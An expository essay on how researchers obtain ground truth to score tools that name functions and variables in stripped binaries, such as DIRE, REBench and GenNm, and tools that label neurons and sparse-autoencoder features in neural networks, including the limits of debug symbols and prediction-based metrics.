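# Ground truth for testing labels: debug symbols in binaries and neural networks with known mechanisms

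## What names in programs and labels on network features are tested against

Ground truth is a set of correct answers that researchers know independently of a method and use to score its output. Reverse engineers, who study programs without the source code, use tools that propose names for a compiled program's functions and variables. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, use tools that write short descriptions of a network's parts. Both fields need ground truth to test these tools. A language model now usually writes the names and descriptions, and they can sound right but be wrong.

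The correct names for the parts of a program exist somewhere, because a programmer chose them. Neural networks usually have no equivalent, because training produces their parts and nobody writes down what each is for. Researchers have therefore started to build networks whose mechanism or features they fix beforehand, and to test labelling methods on those.

### Naming functions and variables

A programmer writes source code in a language such as C, and a compiler translates it into a binary, a file of machine instructions. *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (Abusabha and Hwang, 2026) lists variable types, function boundaries and control structures among the things this translation discards. A compiler can also add debug symbols, which are records that link addresses and storage locations to the source-level names and types (on Linux, usually in the DWARF format). A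 stripped binary has had these records and the symbol names removed. Malware analysts typically have to work with stripped binaries.

A decompiler, such as Ghidra or Hex-Rays, turns machine code back into C-like code and uses placeholders for missing names. *Symbol Preference Aware Generative Models*, a 2023 paper on recovering variable names from stripped binaries, gives a typical example. The function `bmp_create(pb, w, h)`, which sets up a bitmap image, becomes `sub_401580(a1, a2, a3)` after decompilation. The decompiled code keeps the arithmetic, but the reader has to work out that `a2` is a width. A model then renamed the three parameters `img`, `w` and `h`.

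Such guesses are easy to score when the original names are available. Won, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *REBENCH*, a benchmark for this task, describe a program that asks for two integers and prints their sum. The benchmark replaces every name in the decompiled code with a placeholder, so the function becomes `FUNC1`, its argument becomes `VAR1`, and the line that computes the sum becomes `VAR2 = VAR3 + VAR4`. CodeLlama, a language model for code, had to fill in the names.

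| Placeholder | Programmer's name | Model's guess | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| `FUNC1` | `main` | `main` | yes |
| `VAR1` | `argc` | `count` | no |
| `VAR2` | `sum` | `index` | no |
| `VAR3` | `number1` | `num1` | yes |
| `VAR4` | `number2` | `num2` | yes |

The model scored 1.0 for the function name and 0.5 for the variables. The scorer uses a lexicon of programming terms, so it accepts `num1` for `number1`. That rule is debatable, but the programmer's original name for the variable is known.

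### Labelling neurons and features

*Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) defines a neuron as a single unit that takes inputs from other units and outputs one number, its activation. Suppose that a neuron in an audio network activates most strongly on recordings of a siren, a thunderclap and a shout. "Fires on loud sounds" would be a reasonable label. *AND* (Wu, Lin and Weng, 2024) automates this kind of labelling. A captioning model describes each recording, a language model summarises what the captions of the highest-activating recordings have in common, and the system then deletes any point that also appears in the summary for the lowest-activating ones. But the siren, thunderclap and shout are also sudden and alarming, and three recordings aren't enough to determine which of these properties drives the neuron.

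For text models, the practice goes back to OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), which used GPT-4 to write and score explanations of neurons in an older model. Neurons turned out to be hard to label because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Researchers model a feature as a direction in the space of activations, and a space with many dimensions has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions. Features stored this way overlap somewhat, and any one neuron takes part in many of them.

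A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to pull the features apart again. It is a small model that rewrites an activation vector *x* as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + … + fₙ(x)·dₙ

Here b is a constant vector, each d is a feature's direction, and each f(x) is how active that feature is on the input. Training penalises both reconstruction error and total activity, so that most of the f values are zero on any given input. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, a production language model. The residual stream is the vector at each token (a word or a piece of one) that every layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. Their largest SAE had about 34 million features, and fewer than 300 were active on the average token. One of its features responds to references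 to the Golden Gate Bridge.

An SAE's features come with numbers but no names, so a labelling method has to supply the words. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, lists feature 9679 in one layer of GPT-2 Small with the label "loud and alarming sounds" from one language model and "descriptions of loud or disturbing noises" from another, which mean essentially the same thing. The two labels for a different feature, "words related to loud sounds" and "instances of the word 'loud,'" differ in meaning. A sentence about a deafening explosion should activate that feature only if the broader label is right. The output tokens that the feature promotes most include "mouth", "ness" and "est", which look like the endings of *loudmouth*, *loudness* and *loudest*. I think this evidence favours the narrower label, but no record exists that could confirm it.

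### Scoring labels by prediction

Without such a record, researchers mostly test how well a label predicts activations. In the original method, called simulation, a language model reads the label and a text and guesses the activation at every token. The score is the correlation between the guesses and the real values. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, note that only about 1,000 of 307,200 neurons in OpenAI's study reached 0.8. They also caution that a high score may reflect the simulator's own skill at matching patterns.

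Two tests that need less compute have since become common, both described by EleutherAI, an open research group. In each, a language model gets the feature's label and a handful of texts. In detection, the model tries to pick out the texts that activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each text are marked, and the model tries to pick out the texts whose marked tokens activate the feature. Researchers often summarise the results as an AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the rate of correct detections against the rate of false alarms, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

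A label's test result depends heavily on which inputs are used. Many studies have shown human raters only the inputs that activate a neuron most and asked whether the label fits them. According to *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), this measures only recall. For the audio neuron above, the label "sounds" would score as well as "loud sounds", because the raters never see the quiet recordings that the neuron ignores.

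A more basic problem remains even when the tests include inactive texts. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the whole procedure to networks that had learned little or nothing. They took models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models, and compared five variants of each:

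- the ordinary trained model
- the model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept (the vectors that stand for tokens at the input and output)
- the model as it stood before its first training step
- a control with trained weights, which received fresh random noise in place of every token's embedding, so that the same word never looked the same twice

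They trained SAEs on several layers of each variant's residual stream, using 100 million tokens of web text. Each SAE had 64 times as many features as the activations had dimensions, with 32 features active at a time. They drew 100 random features from each SAE and used Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, to write the labels and then perform the fuzzing and detection tests.

In the largest model, the fuzzing curves for the trained and randomised variants overlap, while the control stays near chance. Heap and colleagues plot these aggregate results as curves, but their scores for single features give an idea of the scale. Sixteen randomly sampled features of the trained 6.9-billion-parameter model scored between 0.625 and 0.993, and four features of the control, from layers 0 and 4, scored between 0.464 and 0.565. Randomised versions of the smallest models scored relatively low, and the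 gap between randomised and trained models narrowed as the models grew.

The features help explain the result. A random network still processes the same token in much the same way each time, and an SAE can detect that regularity. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, one feature fires on the token "papers", whether the text concerns abrasive papers, a proofreading service or the papers a driver should carry. Its label mentions the word "papers" but adds that it refers to written documents, which is wrong for abrasive papers. This error hardly affects the score, because anyone who looks for the word "papers" will find the right texts.

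To compare the trained and randomised models, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens. The spread grew from layer to layer in the trained models but stayed low in the randomised ones, where most features were active on only one or a few tokens. Only the trained models had features that were active on many different tokens and still had labels that predicted their activity well, an effect of training that the average score hides.

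The authors conclude that common SAE metrics are "useful but insufficient proxies". They recommend routinely comparing results with those from a randomised network and developing measures of how abstract a feature is. They do not claim that SAEs fail to find meaningful features in trained models. Their experiments cover one model family and one training dataset.

I think the labels could still be true despite this result. A feature in a random network may really fire on "papers", and Heap and colleagues allow that an SAE might faithfully describe the simple computation that a random network performs. But a good prediction score cannot establish that the labelled feature is part of anything the network has learned to do.

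Using people instead of a language model does not fully solve this. *DECODE* (2026) had three experts sort features into five diagnostic categories, and the hand-made labels agreed with the reference set at a macro-F1 (an accuracy measure averaged over the categories, with a maximum of 1) of only 0.60 to 0.65. The paper acknowledges that the reference set was itself the author's interpretation. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), which studies how AI agents use tools, uses Neuronpedia's descriptions as a cross-check and states that it does not treat them as ground truth. Feldhus and Kopf call for a benchmark of network components with agreed "gold" descriptions.

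### Four demands on a ground truth

Besides a gold description, such a benchmark would need to specify the unit, or part of the network, that each label belongs to. In a program, the unit is a function at a known address or a variable at a known place in memory, but in a network the list of units partly depends on the experimenter. Templeton and colleagues divided the activity of the same layer into roughly 1, 4 or 34 million features, depending on the SAE size they chose, and acknowledged that they had no gold-standard way to assess the result.

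It also has to specify the unit's *behaviour*, meaning when the unit is active and how it then affects the rest of the computation. Ordinary test texts may not determine much of this. A person who reads the label "loud sounds" will expect the feature to fire on a description of a loud sound in any wording. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tests this expectation for published labels by rewriting sentences in other languages, scripts and wordings and counting how often the feature fails to fire. To test a feature's effects, an experimenter can switch it on artificially and check whether the network's output changes as expected from the label.

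A separate requirement is the *name*, a correct description in words. Even a complete table of a feature's activations can't show whether to write "loud", "sudden" or "alarming" if those three properties always occur together in the data.

Finally, the test cases should resemble the real targets. Each output neuron of a classifier stands for a class that the designers chose, so its unit, intended behaviour and name are all available. Wu and colleagues used such neurons as ground truth for their audio labels. *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* (2024) did the same with 100 output neurons of an image classifier, on the grounds that the correct concept is missing in most other cases. But people want labels for the neurons in the middle of a network, which have no assigned class, and success in labelling output neurons is weak evidence of success on those.

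Debug symbols come close to meeting all four demands. A tester can take a program that people actually use, compile it with the symbols, and withhold them from the tool. The symbols are an imperfect standard, and Abusabha and Hwang still count the lack of reliable ground truth among the main obstacles in decompilation research. But the answers come from the program itself and existed before the test. An ordinary trained network has no such answers, so experimenters have to build them in. They can compute a network's weights from a written program, train it to follow a chosen circuit (a set of components and connections that carries out a task), or plant features in its data or activations. This leaves open whether a labelling method that finds built-in answers can also be trusted on an ordinary network.

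## How compiling with and without debug symbols recovers the original names

To test a naming tool, a researcher needs a stripped binary and the names that its programmer chose. Both can come from the same source code, in six steps:

1. Compile the source with debug records switched on.
2. Keep that binary for its names, and strip a second copy.
3. Decompile the stripped copy.
4. Match each placeholder to the programmer's name for the same variable or function.
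5. Hide any names that remain in the decompiled code, and ask the tool to fill them in.
6. Score the tool's guesses against the matched names.

The procedure can produce answers for millions of functions because nobody has to decide by hand what each variable means. Most of the steps are routine, but matching is difficult because the decompiler's code differs in more than the names when the debug records are missing.

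### What debug records contain and what stripping removes

DWARF records each function's name and the range of addresses its instructions occupy. It also records each variable's name, type and location. The location may be a register (one of the few storage slots inside the processor) or a position on the stack, the area of memory where a running function keeps its local variables. DWARF also describes types that the programmer defined. For example, for a struct, which bundles several values into one variable, it lists each field's name, type and distance from the start of the struct.

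The processor doesn't use debug symbols. In the addition program from REBench, the machine code for `sum = number1 + number2` reads two numbers from memory, adds them and writes the result to a third location, whether or not another part of the file names that location `sum`. Compilers put DWARF records in separate sections of the file, so a stripping tool can delete them without changing the instructions. The stripped program behaves the same as the original, and each function still starts at the same address. A tester can therefore find a function's name by looking up its address in the unstripped copy.

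The binaries must be fully stripped, or a tool may be able to read some of the answers. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Unleashing the Power of Generative Model in Recovering Variable Names from Stripped Binary*, rebuilt a widely used dataset because some of its binaries were not. Even a fully stripped binary can legitimately keep a few names. If a program uses functions from a shared library, it usually has to keep their names, because the operating system needs them to connect the program to the library. This is why an analyst of real malware can often read a call to `memset`.

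### Matching variables by the instructions that use them

Decompiling both copies and matching them line by line often fails to recover the original names. *DIRE* (Lacomis, Yin and colleagues, 2019) explains that a decompiler uses debug records for more than names, and that the extra information can change the code it produces. In its example, a loop adds the numbers from 0 to 9 to a total. Without symbols, the decompiler produces a `while` loop with variables `v1` and `v2`, but with symbols it produces a `for` loop with variables `i` and `z`.

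The number of variables can change too. Decompilers often turn `return (x + 5);` into code that stores the result in a new variable, `v1`, and returns it. The programmer never wrote that variable, so it has no original name. An earlier method from the same group used rules of thumb to match variables between the two versions, but it aligned only 72.8% of them correctly, which limited the accuracy of any model trained on the results.

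DIRE, a neural network that suggests variable names, comes with a better matching method. Lacomis and colleagues noticed that the decompiled text may change but the underlying instructions do not. They therefore identify each variable by the set of instructions that access it. For the loop, the relevant instructions are these, with their positions in hexadecimal:

| Position | Operation | Without symbols | With symbols |
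|---|---|---|---|
| 492 | set the counter to 0 | `v1` | `i` |
| 49E | add the counter to the total | `v1`, `v2` | `i`, `z` |
| 4A1 | add 1 to the counter | `v1` | `i` |
| 4A5 | compare the counter with 9 | `v1` | `i` |

`v1` and `i` both have the set {492, 49E, 4A1, 4A5}, so they are the same variable. Likewise, `v2` and `z` both have the set {49E}. The method needs the whole set because the instruction at 49E uses both variables, so that address alone does not distinguish them. Two variables in a function can have identical sets, but Lacomis and colleagues found this to be very rare, and they assign no name when it happens.

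Variables that the decompiler invented have no original name to compare with. In Lacomis and colleagues' data, the median function had five variables, three of which had an original name. They left the other variables out of the score. Renaming an invented `v1` to `sum` probably helps the reader, and renaming it to `filename` probably misleads them, but the debug records can't be used to check either name.

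The dataset used to train and test DIRE came from 164,632 distinct x86-64 binaries compiled from C projects on GitHub. It excluded very large functions and those with no variable to rename, which left about 1.26 million functions. Training used 80% of the data, and all functions from the same binary were kept on the same side of the split. DIRE reproduced the programmer's exact name for up to 74.3% of variables. In a function that maps a file into memory, it predicted `fd` and `size` correctly but gave `buf` where the programmer had written `ret`.

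These results are now mainly of historical interest. Only 35.3% of names matched exactly in functions whose code was absent from the training data, so duplicate code accounts for much of the headline figure. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) cites a reported rate of up to 84.15% exact matches for VarBERT, a later model from 2021. VarBERT's developers obtained its training names by the same kind of procedure. They compiled each program into a debug version and a stripped version and mapped the variables between them, according to Abusabha and Hwang.

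### A byte-by-byte map of the stack

REBench, which Won and colleagues published in April 2026, matches variables by where the program stores them. Ghidra decompiles the copy with symbols, and for each function, REBench records each variable's name and type for every byte it occupies on the stack. An `int` in bytes 0 to 3 gets four identical entries. Ghidra then decompiles the stripped copy, and REBench looks up the stack position of each variable Ghidra found in that copy.

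An entry for every byte is useful because a decompiler without symbols often divides the stack differently from the programmer. Won and colleagues illustrate this with a function that reads three numbers and returns their sum. The source code stores the numbers in one variable, `val`, a struct of type `data` with three fields: `int a`, `short b` and `unsigned int c`. With symbols, Ghidra shows `val` and its fields. Without them, it shows three unrelated variables, `local_1c`, `local_18` and `local_14`.

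Ghidra bases these placeholder names on stack positions. The variable `local_1c` starts 28 bytes (hexadecimal 1c) below a reference point in the function's part of the stack, and the other two start 24 and 20 bytes below it. Under the usual layout rules of C, an `int` takes four bytes, a `short` takes two, and an `int` has to start at a multiple of four, so the compiler leaves two unused bytes after `b`.

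| Stack bytes | Distance from the start of `val` | In the source | In the stripped version |
|---|---|---|---|
| −28 to −25 | 0 | `int a` | `int local_1c` |
| −24 to −23 | 4 | `short b` | `short local_18[2]`, first half |
| −22 to −21 | 6 | unused | `short local_18[2]`, second half |
| −20 to −17 | 8 | `unsigned int c` | `int local_14` |

In the pseudocode that Won and colleagues give, all twelve bytes map to `val`, which has the type `data`. Subtracting the start of `val` from the start of each variable shows which field the variable is. `local_18` starts at −24, four bytes after `val` starts at −28, so it must be `b`, which the definition of `data` places at that distance. In the same way, `local_1c` is at distance zero and must be `a`, and `local_14` is at distance eight and must be `c`. The comparison also shows two type errors, because Ghidra labeled `b` and the unused bytes after it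 as an array of two `short` values and did not identify `c` as unsigned.

DIRE's method would have trouble with this example. In the version with symbols, every instruction that touches `a`, `b` or `c` counts as a use of `val`. In the stripped version, those instructions are spread over three variables, so none of the three has the same set as `val`. However, a set of instructions can identify a variable wherever the compiler keeps it, including in a register, whereas REBench's published pseudocode covers only stack positions.

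### Why REBench does not take a simpler route

Won and colleagues reject skipping the second decompilation and taking the list of variables straight from DWARF, because the tool under test has to work with the decompiled code, which often contains a different number of variables. In the struct example, DWARF lists one local variable and the stripped version shows three, so a model that sensibly named all three would not match the list. Won and colleagues also consider DWARF alone redundant, since Ghidra already reads it to reconstruct the stack of the unstripped copy.

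Decompiling only the copy with symbols and blanking out the names would be simpler still, because every blank would have a known answer without any matching. Won and colleagues note that earlier work used decompiled code from binaries with symbols, and they object that this makes the task too easy. The model's input would show that three values belong to one struct, which an analyst of real malware would have to work out.

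REBench therefore takes the list of variables to name from Ghidra's output and the correct names from the programmer's code. Decompiler errors can affect the result. For example, Ghidra sometimes shows variables that the source never contained, such as a stack canary, a value that compilers add to detect memory overflows. The list of variables thus depends partly on the tools, which is also a problem for features in a neural network. But when Ghidra and the programmer divide the stack differently, the debug records show which declared variable each byte belongs to.

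### Hiding the names and scoring the guesses

After matching, REBench puts its numbered placeholders into the stripped code for both names and types. Even a decompiler's own placeholders can reveal the original names. Xu and colleagues point out that decompilers typically build a global variable's placeholder from the variable's address. Two functions in the same program that use the variable may therefore contain the same placeholder. If a model has seen one of them in training together with the real name, it can repeat that name in the test. To avoid this, Xu and colleagues assign whole programs, not individual functions, to training or testing.

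REBench leaves the program's text messages in place, as stripping would. The addition program still contains the prompt "Enter two integers", so the names `num1` and `num2` are fairly easy to guess.

DIRE's main score counts only exact matches. REBench compares names word by word and uses a lexicon to accept synonyms. In an example from Won and colleagues, the programmer named a function `extract_trim_name` and a model guessed `get_file_name`. The word `name` matches exactly, `get` counts as a synonym of `extract`, and `file` does not match `trim`. REBench's score is an F1, which combines precision (the share of guessed words that are right) with recall (the share of the programmer's words that the guess covers) and has a maximum of 1.

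Here Won and colleagues calculate a recall of two thirds, a precision of 1 and an F1 of 0.8. They count the missing `trim` as an error but not the incorrect `file`. If they counted both, precision and F1 would each be two thirds. Programmers often disagree over names, so any rule for scoring them is partly a choice. Types leave less room for opinion, and REBench requires an exact match for them.

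### What naming tools can recover

Won and colleagues built REBench because results from different papers were hard to compare. AsmDepictor, a tool for naming functions, had an F1 of 0.715 on its developers' dataset but only 0.05 in a comparison published with a competing tool, SymGen. The two evaluations used different programs and different methods of preparing the code.

REBench contains 96 open-source projects in C and C++. Won and colleagues compiled them for x86 and x64, the 32-bit and 64-bit versions of the usual PC architecture, and for 32-bit ARM and MIPS, which are common in embedded devices. They compiled for each architecture at four optimisation levels, from O0, where the compiler makes few changes for speed, to O3, where it makes many. They then removed duplicate functions and very short ones, such as those with fewer than ten lines of decompiled code.

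About 302 million lines of decompiled code remain across the sixteen combinations, with 27 million functions and 29 million variables. These totals count many functions more than once because the same source function can appear in every combination.

They tested seven open language models released between 2023 and 2025, each with 13 to 15 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 160,000 functions, 10,000 from each combination, and tested it on 40,000 others. The table gives the highest F1 among the seven models, as a range over the four optimisation levels.

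| Architecture | Function names | Variable names |
|---|---|---|
| x64 | 0.15–0.16 | 0.06–0.21 |
| x86 | 0.37–0.38 | 0.09–0.10 |
| ARM | 0.11–0.13 | 0.13–0.24 |
| MIPS | 0.06–0.07 | 0.05–0.08 |

Even the best models recovered little, although the scoring accepts synonyms. The top scores for variables on x64 and ARM come from O0, the optimization level that changes the code least. Scores were unusually high for function names on x86, where Qwen3, a model from 2025, scored up to 0.38. It scored no more than 0.15 on x64, even though the source projects are the same.

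Some of the errors have little to do with understanding code. Models often left out some of the names that the prompt asked for, or used the same name for several variables. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes answered with Ghidra's own `local_#` placeholders. Won and colleagues also ran the models in a compressed 4-bit form and limited the input to 1,024 tokens. They excluded larger commercial models, so the scores are a poor guide to what the strongest current models could do. But size alone may not help much, since versions of CodeLlama with 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters performed about equally well.

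Won and colleagues also tested the models on 500 functions from ARM device firmware, decompiling each with both Ghidra and IDA Pro. The best F1 for variable names was 0.20 on Ghidra's output and 0.04 on IDA Pro's. The models were fine-tuned only on Ghidra's output, which probably explains most of the drop. For function names, no model scored above 0.09 with either decompiler.

Xu and colleagues report better results on variable names with GenNm, a tool they presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They also take the correct names from debug information, but their datasets and scoring differ from REBench's, so the results are not directly comparable. On two common datasets, GenNm's precision was 5.6 to 11.4 percentage points higher than that of the best earlier tools. The team fine-tuned language models with 2, 7 and 34 billion parameters and added two things that earlier tools lacked.

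The first addition is context from other functions. GenNm guesses the names in each function separately, then passes the guesses to that function's callers and the functions it calls, and guesses again. The second is extra training on the model's own mistakes. When one guess was much closer to the programmer's name than another, Xu and colleagues trained the model to prefer the closer one, so that it would rely less on names that are merely common.

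In one example, a function from a network exploit, the programmer had named three variables `packet`, `ip_hdr` and `ip_hdrlen`. VarBERT predicted `buffer`, `ip_0` and `duk_len`. `buffer` is frequent in the training data for this kind of code, and "duk" comes from an unrelated program. GenNm recovered all three names. The function's own code fitted the headers of several network protocols, so recovering `ip_hdr` depended on the calling context. A second function, which receives this variable as an argument, showed that it was an IP header.

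The name `ip_hdrlen` never occurs in the training data, and neither do the correct names of 16% of the variables in that test set. GenNm's precision on these variables was 22.8%, compared with 17.3% for the best earlier tool and 8.5% for VarBERT. VarBERT can output only names from its training data, so its 8.5% presumably comes from partial credit for names that share a word with the correct one.

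## Where the original names are an unreliable standard

Benchmarks such as REBench treat the programmer's names as the correct answers. This is usually reasonable, but an optimising compiler can separate a name from the code it belonged to, and a model may have already seen the names if its training data contains copies of the tested code. The programmer may also have chosen a name that few others would, and the programs that come with names may differ from the ones analysts need to understand.

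### Variables that optimisation removes

A compiler that doesn't optimise normally gives each variable its own place in memory. An optimising compiler only has to preserve the program's externally visible effects, such as its output. *Where Did My Variable Go?* (Assaiante and Di Luna, 2022) explains that such a compiler can reorder statements, merge variables, or reuse a variable's storage for something else.

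In one of their examples, a program reads the array element `b[i][(j)*k]` inside a loop, at a point where `j` is always zero. The compiler gcc works out that the product is zero too and leaves `j` out of the compiled program, so a decompiler shows no variable for a naming tool to name. DWARF can record a constant value for such a variable, but gcc's entry for `j` had neither a value nor a location. When Assaiante and Di Luna moved the assignment to `j` above the main loop, gcc produced the same machine code but a better debug record, and the debugger could display the variable.

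Won and colleagues counted the functions and variables in REBench at each optimisation level. These are their totals for x64 before filtering, in millions, with the ratio between them:

| Level | Functions | Variables | Variables per function |
|---|---|---|---|
| O0 | 4.64 | 5.92 | 1.28 |
| O1 | 3.99 | 2.28 | 0.57 |
| O2 | 3.97 | 2.22 | 0.56 |
| O3 | 4.18 | 2.51 | 0.60 |

More than half of the variables disappear at the first level of optimisation. Some may still exist in registers, which REBench's published matching procedure does not cover.

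The scores for variable names fall too. On x64, five of the seven models had an F1 between 0.10 and 0.21 at O0, but only 0.04 to 0.06 at the higher levels. The other two, CodeLlama and Llama 2, stayed below 0.05 throughout. Won and colleagues attribute the drop to optimisations that remove clues from the decompiled code, and they conclude that all models do worse on optimised programs. But in their x86 results, six of the seven models scored slightly higher at O3 than at O0. F1 could also drop either because the code is harder to understand or because more of the reference names belong to the wrong variables, and the score can't distinguish between the two.

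This problem affects function names less, because a function that remains after compilation has the same start address in both copies of the binary. The exception is inlining, where the compiler copies a function's instructions into its caller and may drop the separate function.

### Errors in the debug records

A wrong record can give a benchmark a wrong answer, whereas a missing one only removes a test case. In *Who's Debugging the Debuggers?* (2020), Di Luna, Italiano and colleagues searched for wrong records with a system called Debug². It generates random programs, compiles each with and without optimisation, steps through both versions in a debugger and looks for contradictions. One example is a function parameter that shows a value in the optimised version that it never has in the unoptimised one.

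They found 34 bugs: 23 in the LLVM tools, 8 in the GNU tools and 3 in the Rust tools. Developers had confirmed 22 and fixed 14 when the paper appeared. One bug arose at `-Og`, an optimisation level intended for debugging. The debugger listed the variables `i`, `j` and `k` at a line where they don't exist. A benchmark that relied on a record like this could attach a name to unrelated code.

The DWARF format can't link one address to several places in the source, which makes it hard to record that a compiler has merged two identical calculations into one.

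Missing records are harder to detect than wrong ones. The unoptimised program can't serve as a reference, because optimisation may have removed the variable legitimately. Assaiante and Di Luna therefore looked for cases where the value must still exist. For example, if a program passes a variable to an external function, the compiler can't change the value the function receives, so the debugger should be able to show it. Violations of this and two similar rules led them to about 38 defects, of which developers confirmed 24. Three of the confirmed bugs were in the debuggers and the rest in the compilers. Fixing a single gcc bug closed half the gap between `-O1` and `-Og` in the share of variables whose values a debugger could display.

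*Accurate Coverage Metrics for Compiler-Generated Debugging Information* (2024) proposes a way to measure how well DWARF covers a program's local variables. It also points out that nobody has clearly defined what complete and correct debug information would be for optimised code.

These studies show that errors occur in mature compilers, but they do not measure how many of a benchmark's answers are wrong. Both bug hunts used synthetic programs, which may trigger rare faults more often than ordinary software does. The usual precautions are to leave unmatched variables out of the score, as Lacomis and colleagues did for DIRE, and to report each optimisation level separately, as REBench does. A benchmark restricted to O0 would have the most reliable answers, but most software that companies release is optimised.

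### Copied code in the training data

Open-source projects often contain the same functions because they include the same library or one began as a copy of another. A model trained on one copy of a function can recall its variable names when tested on another copy. This helps explain why DIRE's rate of exact matches on functions whose code was not in its training data was less than half its overall rate.

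Banerjee, Pal and colleagues (2021) obtained VarBERT's rate of up to 84.15% on the binaries from DIRE's dataset, so copied code probably raised that figure as well. *Len or index or count, anything but v1* (Pal, Bajaj and colleagues, 2024) presents a later version of VarBERT, with a reported accuracy of about 54% on programs compiled at O2. The difference can't be attributed to duplicates alone, because the test data changed too.

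The newer data still contained duplicates. ndrewh (2024), a GitHub user who examined the released dataset, found that about 19% of functions were duplicates, even when counting only those with identical names and identical normalised code. One example was `xmlwriter_SetProperty`, which probably came from projects that share a dependency.

Pairs such as `free_match_line_list` and `list_free` can look like duplicates if one compares only their normalised code. In the same discussion, ndrewh argued that such pairs should stay in the dataset because their different names suggest that they are different functions. If two functions have the same code but different names, a tool that reads only that code has no basis for getting both names right, and would need to see where the program calls them.

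REBench filters duplicates by comparing both assembly and decompiled code. Won and colleagues chose not to rely on function names because functions with the same name often have different implementations. Filtering duplicates and removing very short functions reduced the number of functions in the x64 programs at O0 from 4.64 million to 2.87 million.

Some copies probably remain, since Won and colleagues acknowledge that functions with the same meaning can look different after optimisation. They plan a filter that compares what functions do. The remaining copies matter particularly in REBench because it compiles every project in sixteen ways. If training and test functions are drawn at random, a model can train on the O1 version of a function and be tested on the O2 version. Putting all of a project's functions in either the training set or the test set would prevent this, although two projects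 could still share a library.

The language models' pretraining data also included large amounts of code. Won and colleagues argue that memorised code is unlikely to help, because decompiled code with placeholders differs so much from the published source. This argument is weaker for a well-known program with distinctive error messages, which REBench leaves in place.

Even without copied functions, a tool can do well by learning which names are popular. In the dataset Xu and colleagues used, the most frequent name appears around 50,000 times and about half of all names appear only once. VarBERT's precision fell from 31.8% to 13.5% on names that were rare in the training data. An average over all variables can hide poor results on the specific, unusual names that would be most useful to an analyst.

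### One programmer's choice

In *How Developers Choose Names*, Feitelson, Mizrahi and colleagues (2021) tested how often programmers choose the same name. Their survey had 234 respondents, about 70% of them students. Each received six of eleven short scenarios, such as a mouse looking for cheese in a maze, and named things in a hypothetical program or explained existing names.

Because the wording of a scenario can suggest an answer, many respondents read it in Hebrew and then wrote names in English. The language of the text made a large difference in a scenario about credit card rewards. The English text used "benefit", and practically everyone who read it put that word in their names. People who read the Hebrew text also wrote "treat", "gift" and "bonus".

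To estimate the chance that two people choose the same name, Feitelson and colleagues took the share p of respondents who gave each name, squared it and added up the results:

P(same name) = p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²

Median agreement across 47 versions of the naming questions was 6.9%. Won and colleagues cite this as the figure for functions, but it also covers variables, constants and data structures. Agreement was highest for the data structure that represents the maze. Of the 35 people who read its Hebrew description, 28 chose the same name, and the formula gives 64.6%. Agreement was lowest for a function that counts ice cream sandwiches, which 47 people gave 44 different names, and the formula gives 2.4%.

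Even 2.4% is too high, because the formula counts every answer as a match with itself. Among the 47 answers, only three of the 1,081 possible pairs match, or about 0.3%. The median must be somewhat too high for the same reason.

Later experiments agree with the original result. *Using Non-Verbal Expressions as a Tool in Naming Research* (2021) found a median of 4.9%. *Reproducing, Extending, and Analyzing Naming Experiments* (Alpern, Lazer and colleagues, 2024) came closer to a naming tool's task, since participants in two of its three experiments named variables in actual code. In one of them, 45 people saw three short Python functions from GitHub, with each function's name replaced by `foo` and each variable's name by a single letter. The median chance of agreement was 4.1% over the fifteen variables in these functions and 6.0% over all 35 variables in the two experiments.

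Naming tools could score higher than these percentages, because the experiments left out loop counters, which most programmers call `i`, and real programs contain many such conventional names. But for a variable with a more specific purpose, a scorer that accepts only the original name would reject most of the names that other programmers would give it.

People often choose different names for a variable even when they agree on its purpose. In Alpern and colleagues' other code-based experiment, a constant held the number of points for a correct answer in a quiz. Participants' names for it included `correct_answer_score`, `points_per_question` and `question_val`. About 95% of the names mentioned the score in some form, but some assigned the points to the question and others to the answer. A scorer that gives partial credit for synonyms can match "points" with "score", but it would still count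 "question" as an error if the programmer had written "answer", even though a name using either word can describe the constant correctly.

The original name isn't always the best one, either. In a second experiment, Feitelson and colleagues asked people to decide which concepts a name should contain before choosing the words. Two independent judges preferred the resulting names to those from the first experiment by two to one. DIRE predicted `buf` for a variable the programmer had called `ret`, which counted as an error. But `ret` usually just means "return value", so `buf` may well be more informative.

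A name can also leave a function's behaviour unclear. Almost everyone in the survey understood that `arrangeFilesByName` sorts files, but 49 people thought `pay(hours, rate)` calculates a worker's pay and 36 thought it transfers the money. An analyst would want to know which it does, and could find out from the code.

Some names are wrong. Feitelson and colleagues mention earlier work on misleading names, such as a "set" method that returns a value. They also mention an experiment in which misleading names were worse for readers than meaningless letters. A tool that accurately described a misleadingly named function would lose points when its label was compared with the original name.

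The common remedy is to accept synonyms. REBench does this with a lexicon, and scores drop sharply without it because a guess of `calc_sum` for `compute_total` then gets no credit. A benchmark could also collect several names for each variable, or ask programmers whether a guess fits the code. This would be fairer to the tools, but people would have to judge each case, a step that debug symbols otherwise make unnecessary.

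### Programs whose names are available

Testers can score a tool only on programs whose original names are available, but analysts need it for programs whose names are missing. REBench's projects are all open source, and Won and colleagues excluded firmware without source code because they would have had no correct names for it. Malware writers and device manufacturers may write different kinds of programs from the ones tested and follow different naming habits.

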